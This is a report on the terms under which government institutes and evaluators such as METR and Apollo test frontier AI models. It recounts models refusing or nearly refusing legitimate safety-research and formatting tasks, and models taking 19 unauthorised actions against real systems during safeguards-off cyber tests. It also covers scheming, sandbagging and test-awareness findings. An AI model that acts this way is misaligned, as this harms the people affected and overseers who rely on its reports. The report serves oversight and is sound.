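# How frontier AI developers have given outsiders access to their models since 2023, and what their choices show

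## What is an access arrangement, and what can a company's choice of one show?

Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French company Mistral also joined the early government talks on testing. Since 2023, frontier developers have let some outsiders test or study their models. An access arrangement is an agreement or programme under which a developer lets outsiders test or study its models, systems or records. Under some arrangements, a government laboratory tests an unreleased model for signs that it could help someone build a biological weapon. Under others, a university researcher gets money to spend on a product that is available to any paying customer.

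A developer can grant or refuse access because it holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. Some developers publish the weights of some models, and anyone can then download and study them without asking. The strongest models are mostly closed, so the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers see only the answers. Without the developer's permission, an outsider can test only the public product. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three problems with this in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The product's safety filters hide how much the model could do without them, and query limits can keep a sample too small for statistics. Worst of all, the tester finds a dangerous ability only after the public already has it.

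Developers have given access through four main channels. The first is government institutes, which test models for risks to national security and public safety, often before release. The most important are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025). Both work under agreements with the companies. The second is external evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or assess its safety practices, usually under contract. Two that come up repeatedly are METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. The third is the NAIRR pilot, a trial version of a US National AI Research Resource, which gives US researchers who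 apply computing time, data and model access provided by agencies and companies. The fourth is the developers' own credit programmes and fellowships.

### The terms that distinguish one arrangement from another

"The company gives outsiders access" could describe any of these, so a comparison needs finer questions. Six cover most of what matters:

1. Who selects the outsider? The developer may pick, a government may send its own institute, or a panel may choose among applicants.
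2. How deep does access to the model go? It can stop at typing in prompts or extend to the model's inner workings.
3. What internal information does the developer share about training, safeguards and its own test results?
4. How much time does the outsider get, and does it fall before the public release?
5. Who pays, and in what form? Some outsiders receive money, others only API credits, which are prepaid use of a model through the developer's programming interface, without sight of its inner workings.
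6. Who controls publication? With an approval right the developer can stop a report altogether. With a redaction right it can only remove specified information from a report that it cannot otherwise stop.

Charnock and colleagues build their taxonomy around depth, information and time. They leave out selection, payment and publication, which is reasonable in a paper about how to run a good test. But those terms matter a great deal to the public, because even the deepest access does little for them if the developer picks a friendly tester and can withhold the report.

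### Depth of access

The "box" terms used here follow Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, the outsider sends the model inputs and sees only its outputs. Charnock and colleagues include in this category several kinds of access that ordinary customers never get: versions of the model from different points in training, the raw chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before its answer, often hidden or summarised for users), a "helpful-only" version trained without refusals, and the ability to switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. Safeguards-off access, which lets a tester measure a model's full capability with its refusals or misuse filters reduced or removed, therefore still counts as black-box.

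These extras help a tester distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that declines to. Black-box testers cannot try every input, so their results depend on how clever their prompts are. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves).

Grey-box access lets an outsider see or change part of how a model works. The outsider might read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, look at some of its internal activity, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on the outsider's own data. The probabilities help testers measure rare behavior. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who samples 500 replies has about a 95% chance of never seeing it, while a tester who can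 read the probabilities can compute how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. The probabilities also create a risk for the developer, because a skilled outsider can use them to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

White-box access means full access to the model's internal activity and its gradients (which measure how changing each weight would change the output), and freedom to retrain the model towards any goal the tester sets. Testers can then look for abilities that prompting did not reveal, or for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. This access also increases risk, because an outsider with enough of this data might reconstruct part of the model, or conceivably the weights. A developer can lower that risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and having the outsider work through a controlled interface or on site.

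*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because an auditor can easily query an AI system repeatedly and the answers faithfully reflect how it would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, which is compatible with its being the minimum for an informative one. The case for deeper access has a gap, because the evidence that white-box methods uncover more comes from open models. Charnock and colleagues, working from public information up to January 2026, found no external evaluator who had piloted these methods on a closed model.

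### Information and time

A tester who knows nothing about how the developer built and configured a model can misread the results. If the model fails to answer a question about pathogens, it may lack the knowledge, or its standing instructions may forbid the answer. The tester needs to see those instructions to tell which. Charnock and colleagues sort such information into four groups (training data, deployment settings, internal test results, safety measures) and grade the disclosure in each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal test results, a minimal disclosure is little more than an assurance, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A substantial disclosure would describe the methods and sample sizes, and a comprehensive one would include full reports and transcripts. The fullest disclosures would also be the most useful to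 a competitor or an attacker if they leaked.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that in three weeks or less, testers can run existing tools and catch obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer periods tie up the developer's staff and may delay the launch. They also give the developer more time to change the model, so the released version may differ from the one outsiders tested.

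A generous term in an access arrangement does not make up for a restrictive one. A large set of internal documents is of little use to a team with five days to read it, and reading documents will not expose a backdoor that only white-box methods can find. Access to word probabilities can partly make up for a lack of time, because it gives testers firmer results from fewer samples.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three terms into levels:

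| Level | Model access | Internal information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and raw chain of thought | Minimal for the most part, with more detail on safety measures | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and filter responses | Adds deployment settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
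| AL3 | Adds full internal activity, gradients and free retraining | Adds make-up of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

They match these levels to the Code's three standards of "appropriate" access, with AL1 as current "best practice", and they think developers could clearly provide AL2 today. The match is their own reading of a document that is open to interpretation, and they concede that companies may give more access than they disclose. The time column also fits poorly with their own evidence, since a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls short of the lowest level, whatever else Anthropic provided. A single label can therefore mislead, so it is safer to compare developers one term at a time.

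### What the developers promised in 2023

The public promises of 2023 settled very few of these terms. In July the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), each company committed to internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or reveal a dangerous ability. The red-teaming would involve "independent domain experts" and cover biological and cyber risks, among others. Each company would also publish a report with its safety evaluations for every significant new release.

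The promise applied only to models more powerful than those then on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and only until regulation covered the same issues. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) pointed out that the commitments gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The companies also promised to guard unreleased weights as core intellectual property and to limit access to people "whose job function requires it". Letting an outside expert send prompts is consistent with both promises, but a request for the weights conflicts with the second. Eight more companies made commitments in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

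In November 2023 the UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the summit's closing statement on testing, said that governments had an increasing role in ensuring that external evaluations take place before and after deployment. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and asked it to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) that the public should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework". The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic welcomed the institute.

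Only one of the six terms changed at Bletchley, which was who chooses the testers. In July the companies had kept that choice to themselves, but in November they accepted that a government body might do the testing. The July document left the reports to the companies, while the governments at Bletchley planned to share results with one another where they could do so safely. Neither document specified how deep a tester could go, how long the test would last or who would pay for it.

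### Reading a preference off a choice

Because the terms were so open, developers had room to choose, and their choices may show their priorities. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what someone values from what they choose among the options available to them. Paul Samuelson began this programme in 1938 to base economics on observable behaviour instead of unobservable utility (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). In its simplest version, a person who picks X when Y was also available treats X as at least as good as Y (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on preferences).

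Beck gives an example of a mistaken inference from a choice. Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi, and an observer concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful. But Sam thought it was avocado cream. The observer needed to know what Sam believed the food was to infer Sam's taste from the choice. If wasabi had been the only food on the table, the choice would show little more than that Sam was hungry. If Sam refused it because of an allergy, the refusal would not show whether Sam likes the flavour.

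A developer that gives evaluators a week may care more about its launch date than about the test, or its managers may believe that a week is enough. One that allows 20 days because a regulator demands it shows only that it complies. An offer is weak evidence that a developer values outside scrutiny if the developer gives up almost nothing to make it. Delaying a launch is stronger evidence. Even knowing the managers' beliefs would not settle what the developer prefers. Berneman argues in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that choices would not reveal preferences even if an observer could take the chooser's beliefs as given, because belief and preference together are not sufficient for a choice.

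Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, went further and urged economists to abandon the notion as unclear. He was objecting to the demand that economics avoid all reference to mental states. We can accept his point and still treat a choice as evidence, as long as we also ask what the chooser believed and could afford. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that institutions have no states of mind, so their "preferences" are only reconstructions from behaviour. Saying that OpenAI prefers short tests therefore means that its decisions fit that pattern. Its executives do have beliefs and wants, but they may disagree with one another, and concern for the company's reputation may influence what they say in public.

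Refusals are the hardest choice to interpret, because a developer can have good reasons for one. A leaked list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and an evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, which is scarce just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a dedicated liaison. If they are right, security and staffing concerns justify fewer refusals than developers might claim. But they based that view on the literature and did not estimate what the measures would cost at any AI company. They also accept that some of the more promising privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome to use at scale.

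Comparing similar cases is a better test. If a developer refuses one evaluator access that it gave to another with similar security, or that a rival of similar size routinely gives, then security and staffing explain less of the refusal, and reluctance becomes a more plausible explanation.

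## What access have government testing institutes been given?

Two government institutes, CAISI in the US and UK AISI in Britain, have asked most of the leading developers for roughly the same access, which makes them a good starting point for comparing developers. Both institutes depend on the developers' consent for this access. Since 2024 they have tested unreleased models from several companies, sometimes with the safeguards off. The public knows that these tests happen but much less about their terms.

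### The American agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the institute would receive "major new models" from each company before and after public release. It would also work with the companies to evaluate the models and reduce their risks. It is unclear which models count as "major," and the public summary set no minimum testing time and no rule about versions without safeguards.

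Both companies welcomed the deals. SC Magazine reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it important that pre-release testing happen "at the national level", and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark looked forward to a test of the company's next model. Altman may also have supported the institute because OpenAI preferred dealing with one federal laboratory to dealing with state regulators, as California was then debating a contested AI safety bill. Anthropic had publicly asked in 2023 for another $15 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses the testing institute. The request showed support for outside testing, but asking for public money required little of the company.

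Howard Lutnick, the Trump administration's commerce secretary, presented the institute's renaming as CAISI in June 2025 as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out that the institute's work changed less than its name did. CAISI continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

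On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identifies those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public account of the terms. CAISI may evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do other research on them. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified settings.

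The word "frequently" does not show whether a developer must supply such a version when CAISI asks for one, or which developers do so. The Microsoft and xAI agreements were new on the day NIST wrote the sentence, so "frequently" probably refers mostly to companies that had worked with CAISI before.

NIST also reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. If they all took place after the first agreements, that is about two a month. CAISI clearly uses its access regularly. But NIST does not break the number down by developer or release date, and a quick check of an updated model could count the same as a long study of a new one. The total therefore does not show how many were thorough pre-deployment tests.

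The stated purpose of the agreements also widened. In 2024 the institute talked about evaluation and risk, and in 2026 NIST added that the agreements would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". A developer that hands over an unreleased model is therefore also showing its government how far ahead of foreign rivals it is, which some developers may welcome.

### Who has signed

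After the May announcement, Tom's Hardware counted five major American labs and said all of them were now taking part. Seven weeks later, The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), drawing on a New York Times report, described a sixth, Meta, as the only major US developer that had not agreed to federal review. Officials had been pressing Meta by email, and a spokesperson said the company expected to sign soon.

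Meta's absence mattered more in 2026 than it would have a year or two earlier. The government could study Meta's Llama models without permission because Meta had published their weights, but Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, is closed.

Meta then attended a White House meeting on 4 August, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies there agreed to a new voluntary framework for federal review. That framework is separate from a testing agreement with CAISI, and it is unclear whether Meta has signed one. Amazon's position is even less clear. It joined the White House commitments of 2023, but NIST did not list it in May, and neither press count of the major developers includes it.

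### The 30-day review

The August framework came out of an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order set up a second route for government access, next to the CAISI agreements, and it works in steps:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking and other advanced cyber tasks, and set a threshold.
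2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes that decision. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

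The order invites reviews of up to 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days. That is about the minimum testing time that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, but still roughly four times the week that external evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They must consult NIST, among other offices, but the order does not mention CAISI. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities. Under the order's threshold, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not count as covered, although CAISI tests for that danger. The final framework may be broader. Reports that Nolan cites describe covered models as closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody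 had clearly defined the last two terms.

Other details also come from unnamed sources. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, whereas earlier plans had allowed for early versions. Testing later makes the tested model more likely to match the released one, but a developer that learns of a serious flaw a month before launch has little time to retrain the model. Open-weight models seem to fall outside the framework, which would exempt the Chinese releases that most worry US officials. Some American companies that publish their weights fear that customers will move to closed models that the government has vetted.

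During the review, submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Developers use their own unreleased models for research and programming, so if the limit is real and officials enforce it, a company that submits a model would lose some of that use for up to a month. Its consent would then be better evidence than a press statement of how much it values government review or fears the alternative.

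The public cannot check any of this because the administration decided not to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still secret. People who otherwise disagree have complained about the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the scheme is more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work in the open.

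The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These already have secure buildings and staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. They would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

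The three American arrangements look like this when set against the six terms, as far as FedScoop, NIST, Nolan and the June order describe them:

| Term | Memoranda of August 2024 | CAISI agreements of May 2026 | Framework of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Officials from several agencies |
| Model access | "Major new models", before and after release | Before and after release, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed | Closed models close to launch |
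| Internal information | Not stated | "Information-sharing", without details | Not public |
| Time | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 30 days |
| Payment | Not stated | Not stated | Not public |
| Publication | Not stated | Not stated | Not public, though the order calls for nondisclosure rules |

The government did not disclose the details of the CAISI agreements either, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers have the right to approve CAISI's reports. By the summer of 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The developers may have had nothing to do with this, but outsiders cannot know while the agreements are unpublished.

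### Britain's access record

In spring 2024, months after the Bletchley summit, press reports said that some developers had not given the UK institute pre-release access. The summit had left the terms so vague that a developer could delay access without clearly breaking its promise.

UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two institutes, FedScoop reports. The US institute therefore saw test results for an unreleased Anthropic model two months before it had any agreement with the company. When institutes share results, a developer that gives one of them access to a model also gives the other some information about it.

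UK AISI has since reached an agreement with Microsoft, which the company announced in May 2026 alongside its American one. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes a statement in which Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave the company's reasons: testing builds trust in AI systems and helps the company "stay ahead of risks" such as AI-driven cyberattacks.

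Two pieces of UK AISI's recent work show more about its access than the announcements do. One is a study of whether models would sabotage safety research, and the other is a series of cyber tests in July 2026 that went wrong.

### Reading one company's reasoning and not the other's

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether four models would quietly do a bad job if an AI company used them as research assistants and asked them to help make AI systems safer. The testers had the full chain of thought for the three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5), but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

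The tests were simulations in which a second AI model played the human user and made up the results whenever the tested model tried to run a program or open a file. The second model could also rewind the conversation and try another approach. The instructions described the tested model as an assistant working inside an AI company, and its tasks included writing training data that would make another model less inclined to preserve itself. In some versions, the data was for training the tested model itself. An automated grader flagged suspicious work, and people then read transcripts. They found no clear sabotage by any model. The flagged cases they read were false alarms, and in most of them the model had given a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice.

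A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, so Souly and colleagues also counted how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, and GPT-5 never did.

GPT-5's count of zero is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the count covers only what a model writes down, and the testers could not read most of what GPT-5 wrote before answering. GPT-5 also produces less visible text than the Claude models while it uses tools. The zero is still some evidence, because the Claude models mentioned testing fairly often even with reasoning switched off, so suspicions can appear in ordinary output. But the count would also be zero if GPT-5 had recognised every scenario as a test only in its hidden reasoning.

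Access to a model's reasoning also let the testers see when it nearly refused a task. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often declined to help with the safety research, for example because they objected to making models less able to report wrongdoing. In Opus 4.5's chain of thought, the testers could also see it move towards a refusal, decide it was overthinking, and continue with the task. GPT-5 did not refuse in this way, but only its reasoning could show whether it ever came close.

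The case study shows that Anthropic let a government tester read its models' full reasoning, and that the results for GPT-5 are incomplete because the testers lacked the same access. This is not enough to conclude that Anthropic is open with government testers and OpenAI is not. The study was mainly of an unreleased Anthropic model, and GPT-5 may have been included for comparison, in which case the testers might have used the access that any customer has. Souly and colleagues give no reason for the difference and do not report that OpenAI turned down a request. OpenAI may have given fuller access in other tests.

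The access Anthropic gave also appears to have had limits. The testers wanted the simulation to resemble Anthropic's own researchers using Claude Code, the company's programming tool. To build it, they intercepted the requests Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and inferred its design from them, which a skilled customer could also have done. For examples of real use, they took logs of their own staff's coding sessions. The models could hardly tell those sessions from simulated versions of the same everyday tasks, and the best model was right only 62% of the time. The models recognized the sabotage scenarios as tests much more easily, often because the stakes were much higher than in the institute's ordinary coding work. Logs from Anthropic, where staff use Claude for safety research, would have given the testers a better standard of realism. The testers had good access to the model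 but apparently much less access to internal information.

The testers also ran into refusals when they used the public product for their own work. Sonnet 4.5 once declined to help format the scenario descriptions, and its stated reason was that the research involved deception.

### What a government brings to a test

A private evaluator could have run the sabotage study, but other tests are much harder to run outside government. To find out whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon would work, a tester has to know the right answer and which step amateurs usually get wrong. Governments keep much of that information secret. A private evaluator without security clearances has to rely on published science and stand-in questions, so it may miss a dangerous answer or flag a harmless one. CAISI can call on specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, and its agreements allow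 it to test in classified settings, where it can compare a model's answers with what the government knows.

Secure facilities also weaken one of the developers' better reasons for refusing deep access, which is the risk that an unreleased model will be stolen. That risk is lower at a guarded government site than on an evaluator's rented cloud servers, so governments should be the natural candidates for white-box access. Yet nothing that NIST describes goes beyond what Charnock and colleagues count as black-box access. The classified work may involve deeper access without outsiders knowing.

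Unlike a nonprofit evaluator, a government is also a regulator and a large customer. NIST calls CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing. A developer that cooperates gets to know the officials who may later write rules or buy its products, and can tell other customers that the government has examined its model.

Anthropic kept and renegotiated its CAISI agreement while it was in dispute with other parts of the same administration. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, after it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still open in May. Anthropic may have kept the agreement because it valued the testing itself or because it wanted to stay on good terms with part of the government, and the decision alone doesn't show which.

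### The danger of testing without safeguards

In July 2026, AI models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a UK AISI test. The institute was measuring how well models from Anthropic and OpenAI could attack simulated computer networks. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and given the models internet access to make the conditions closer to a real attacker's. It later identified 19 unauthorised actions. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and that the 19 came from a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents.

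According to OpenAI's (2026) timeline, the evaluation began on 25 July, and the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. They told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August. Researchers still do not fully understand why the models moved on to real systems. The institute considers the instructions a possible contributing cause, because they named the networks that the models could attack but did not explain how the models could use the open internet.

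Testing a model with its safeguards off is dangerous if the test is badly contained, whether a government or a private company runs it. In the same month, OpenAI learned that its models had reached the internet during tests by Irregular, a private security company, because of a configuration error. These events give developers a better argument for hesitating to remove safeguards for outsiders than they had in 2024, when the objection was mostly about leaks.

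The argument supports stricter containment more clearly than refusing access. UK AISI began to build new network controls and real-time monitoring. OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how quickly testers must report an incident. It did not announce an end to such access. The review could lead to safer tests with the same access or give OpenAI more grounds to refuse requests, and the requests it grants from now on will show which has happened.

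### What the institutes cannot do

Neither institute can demand a model or delay a release. If CAISI finds something alarming in a model before launch, it can warn the developer, but the developer can still release it. In May 2026, the day before the CAISI announcement, the press reported that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The June order instead asked officials to design a voluntary framework, and it stated that nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

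The wider government has more power over developers than its testers do. The Next Web reports that, in the same month as the order, the government directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic found this directive so impractical to enforce that it switched both models off worldwide. The account does not connect the directive with a CAISI test, but any developer deciding that summer whether to accept a "voluntary" review had just watched the government force a rival's models off the market. Consent under those conditions is poor evidence that a company wants outside scrutiny, especially in the case of Meta, which agreed only after weeks of pressure.

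CAISI is also fragile. It has no permanent basis in law, and the draft bills that would give it one had not passed by May 2026. In April its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials were uneasy about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the Associated Press reported in November that the head of NIST was filling in. By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, although most of the leading developers are American. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money and support. Like Anthropic's request in 2023, this one is easy to make, but a company that wanted weak testers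 would be unlikely to make it.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress a finding to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen, but because the reports are unpublished, it would be hard for outsiders to notice if appointees had interfered with a finding.

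Under the newest proposals, CAISI would still have to ask for a model before its release, and a developer could still refuse. The companies' White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton describes incident reporting as a central priority, and the force is considering whether to make it mandatory. Such a rule would require developers to tell the government about harm that had already happened.

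## On what terms did METR, Apollo and other evaluators work before autumn 2026?

METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people concluded that it had audited them. METR publicly corrected this, writing that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model, because the tests were informal pilots or research collaborations and gave no meaningful oversight.

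METR was called ARC Evals when it tested GPT-4, and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had been a researcher at OpenAI for three years. She left in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop such tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR became independent in December 2023.

METR gave three reasons for rejecting the label. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to influence a release decision. And its access was too limited for a proper evaluation.

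OpenAI had conceded much of the last point in the GPT-4 system card, the document on testing and risks that it published with the model. The testers had several early versions, could not fine-tune them and never received the version that OpenAI released. The published findings were therefore about weaker versions than the released one, which could take in longer texts and was better at some kinds of problem-solving. Weaknesses in those areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require the testers to fine-tune the model themselves and to test the final version.

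When METR wrote the statement, it wanted a formal arrangement with guaranteed access but did not have one. By the summer of 2026 it had studied unreleased models at four companies and published a report that none of them could veto, though other terms had changed much less.

### Permission to publish

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may use their work in research and academic publications if the use is non-commercial, the text discloses no confidential information, and OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

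The contract's broad definition of "confidential information" covers OpenAI's unreleased models and everything they produce, including a tester's results from using them. Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on the date of the planned publication, so this part of the definition no longer covers a tester's results once the model is on the market. If OpenAI keeps the model in-house, the results stay confidential. The terms of the contract are also confidential, so a tester cannot freely tell the public how much control it has accepted.

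Another excerpt, which refers to researchers, has looser terms. Most confidentiality obligations end after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers can freely publish academic results they got from the public version of a model. OpenAI calls all the excerpts illustrative, and individual contracts may differ.

A developer's check for accuracy can improve a report, since outsiders sometimes misunderstand systems they have known for only a few weeks. But the two sides often disagree about what is accurate. An evaluator may read a model's reasoning as a plan to deceive its user, while the developer reads the same text as confusion. If the developer also has the right to approve the report, it can settle the disagreement in its own favour.

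OpenAI has not used this power to block all bad news. It reviewed and approved Apollo Research's report on o1, a model it released in 2024. Apollo found that several leading models could scheme, meaning that they could pursue a goal covertly while appearing to cooperate. The press widely covered these findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI. But outsiders see only the reports that OpenAI approved, so they do not know how many it blocked or how many an evaluator softened in advance.

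Other companies had terms like OpenAI's. Reuters saw contract language, already in use between AI companies and evaluators, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies usually impose similar clauses on the firms they work with. The clauses cause difficulty here because, according to a person who knew of past dealings with the companies, the information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may be the same information an outsider needs to judge a risk. For example, how a developer trained a model is a trade secret, but it may also explain why the model misbehaves.

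Some of the silence is the evaluators' own policy. Under the confidentiality rules METR described in February 2026, only the researchers who work on an unreleased model know which company made it, and everyone refers to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff may not draw on non-public information when they comment on AI companies. Outside official communications, they should also avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company has anything close to a certain capability.

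These rules make it easier for a developer to trust METR with a secret, but they also hide refusals. METR warns its staff that even confirming they lack access to something gives away information by exclusion. So if a developer turns METR down, the public will probably not hear about it from METR, and a count of known arrangements cannot show how many requests developers refused.

### What evaluators could see

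Access to OpenAI's models had improved by the time it released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI gave outside organisations early versions of the model and a selection of its own test results. Where necessary, it agreed not to record what the testers typed or what the model answered. Organisations that tested for cyber and biological dangers could use the model with and without its safeguards. Several others could read the chain of thought directly, so UK AISI's lack of access to GPT-5's reasoning in its sabotage study cannot have been due to a blanket ban.

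By default, OpenAI shares models that are public or ready for the public. It provides deeper access "when the evaluations necessitate it", and OpenAI appears to decide when they do. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a joint body of the leading developers, leaves similar discretion in its guidance. It says that the companies' internal teams carry out the main risk assessments and that outside assessors can complement them "where appropriate".

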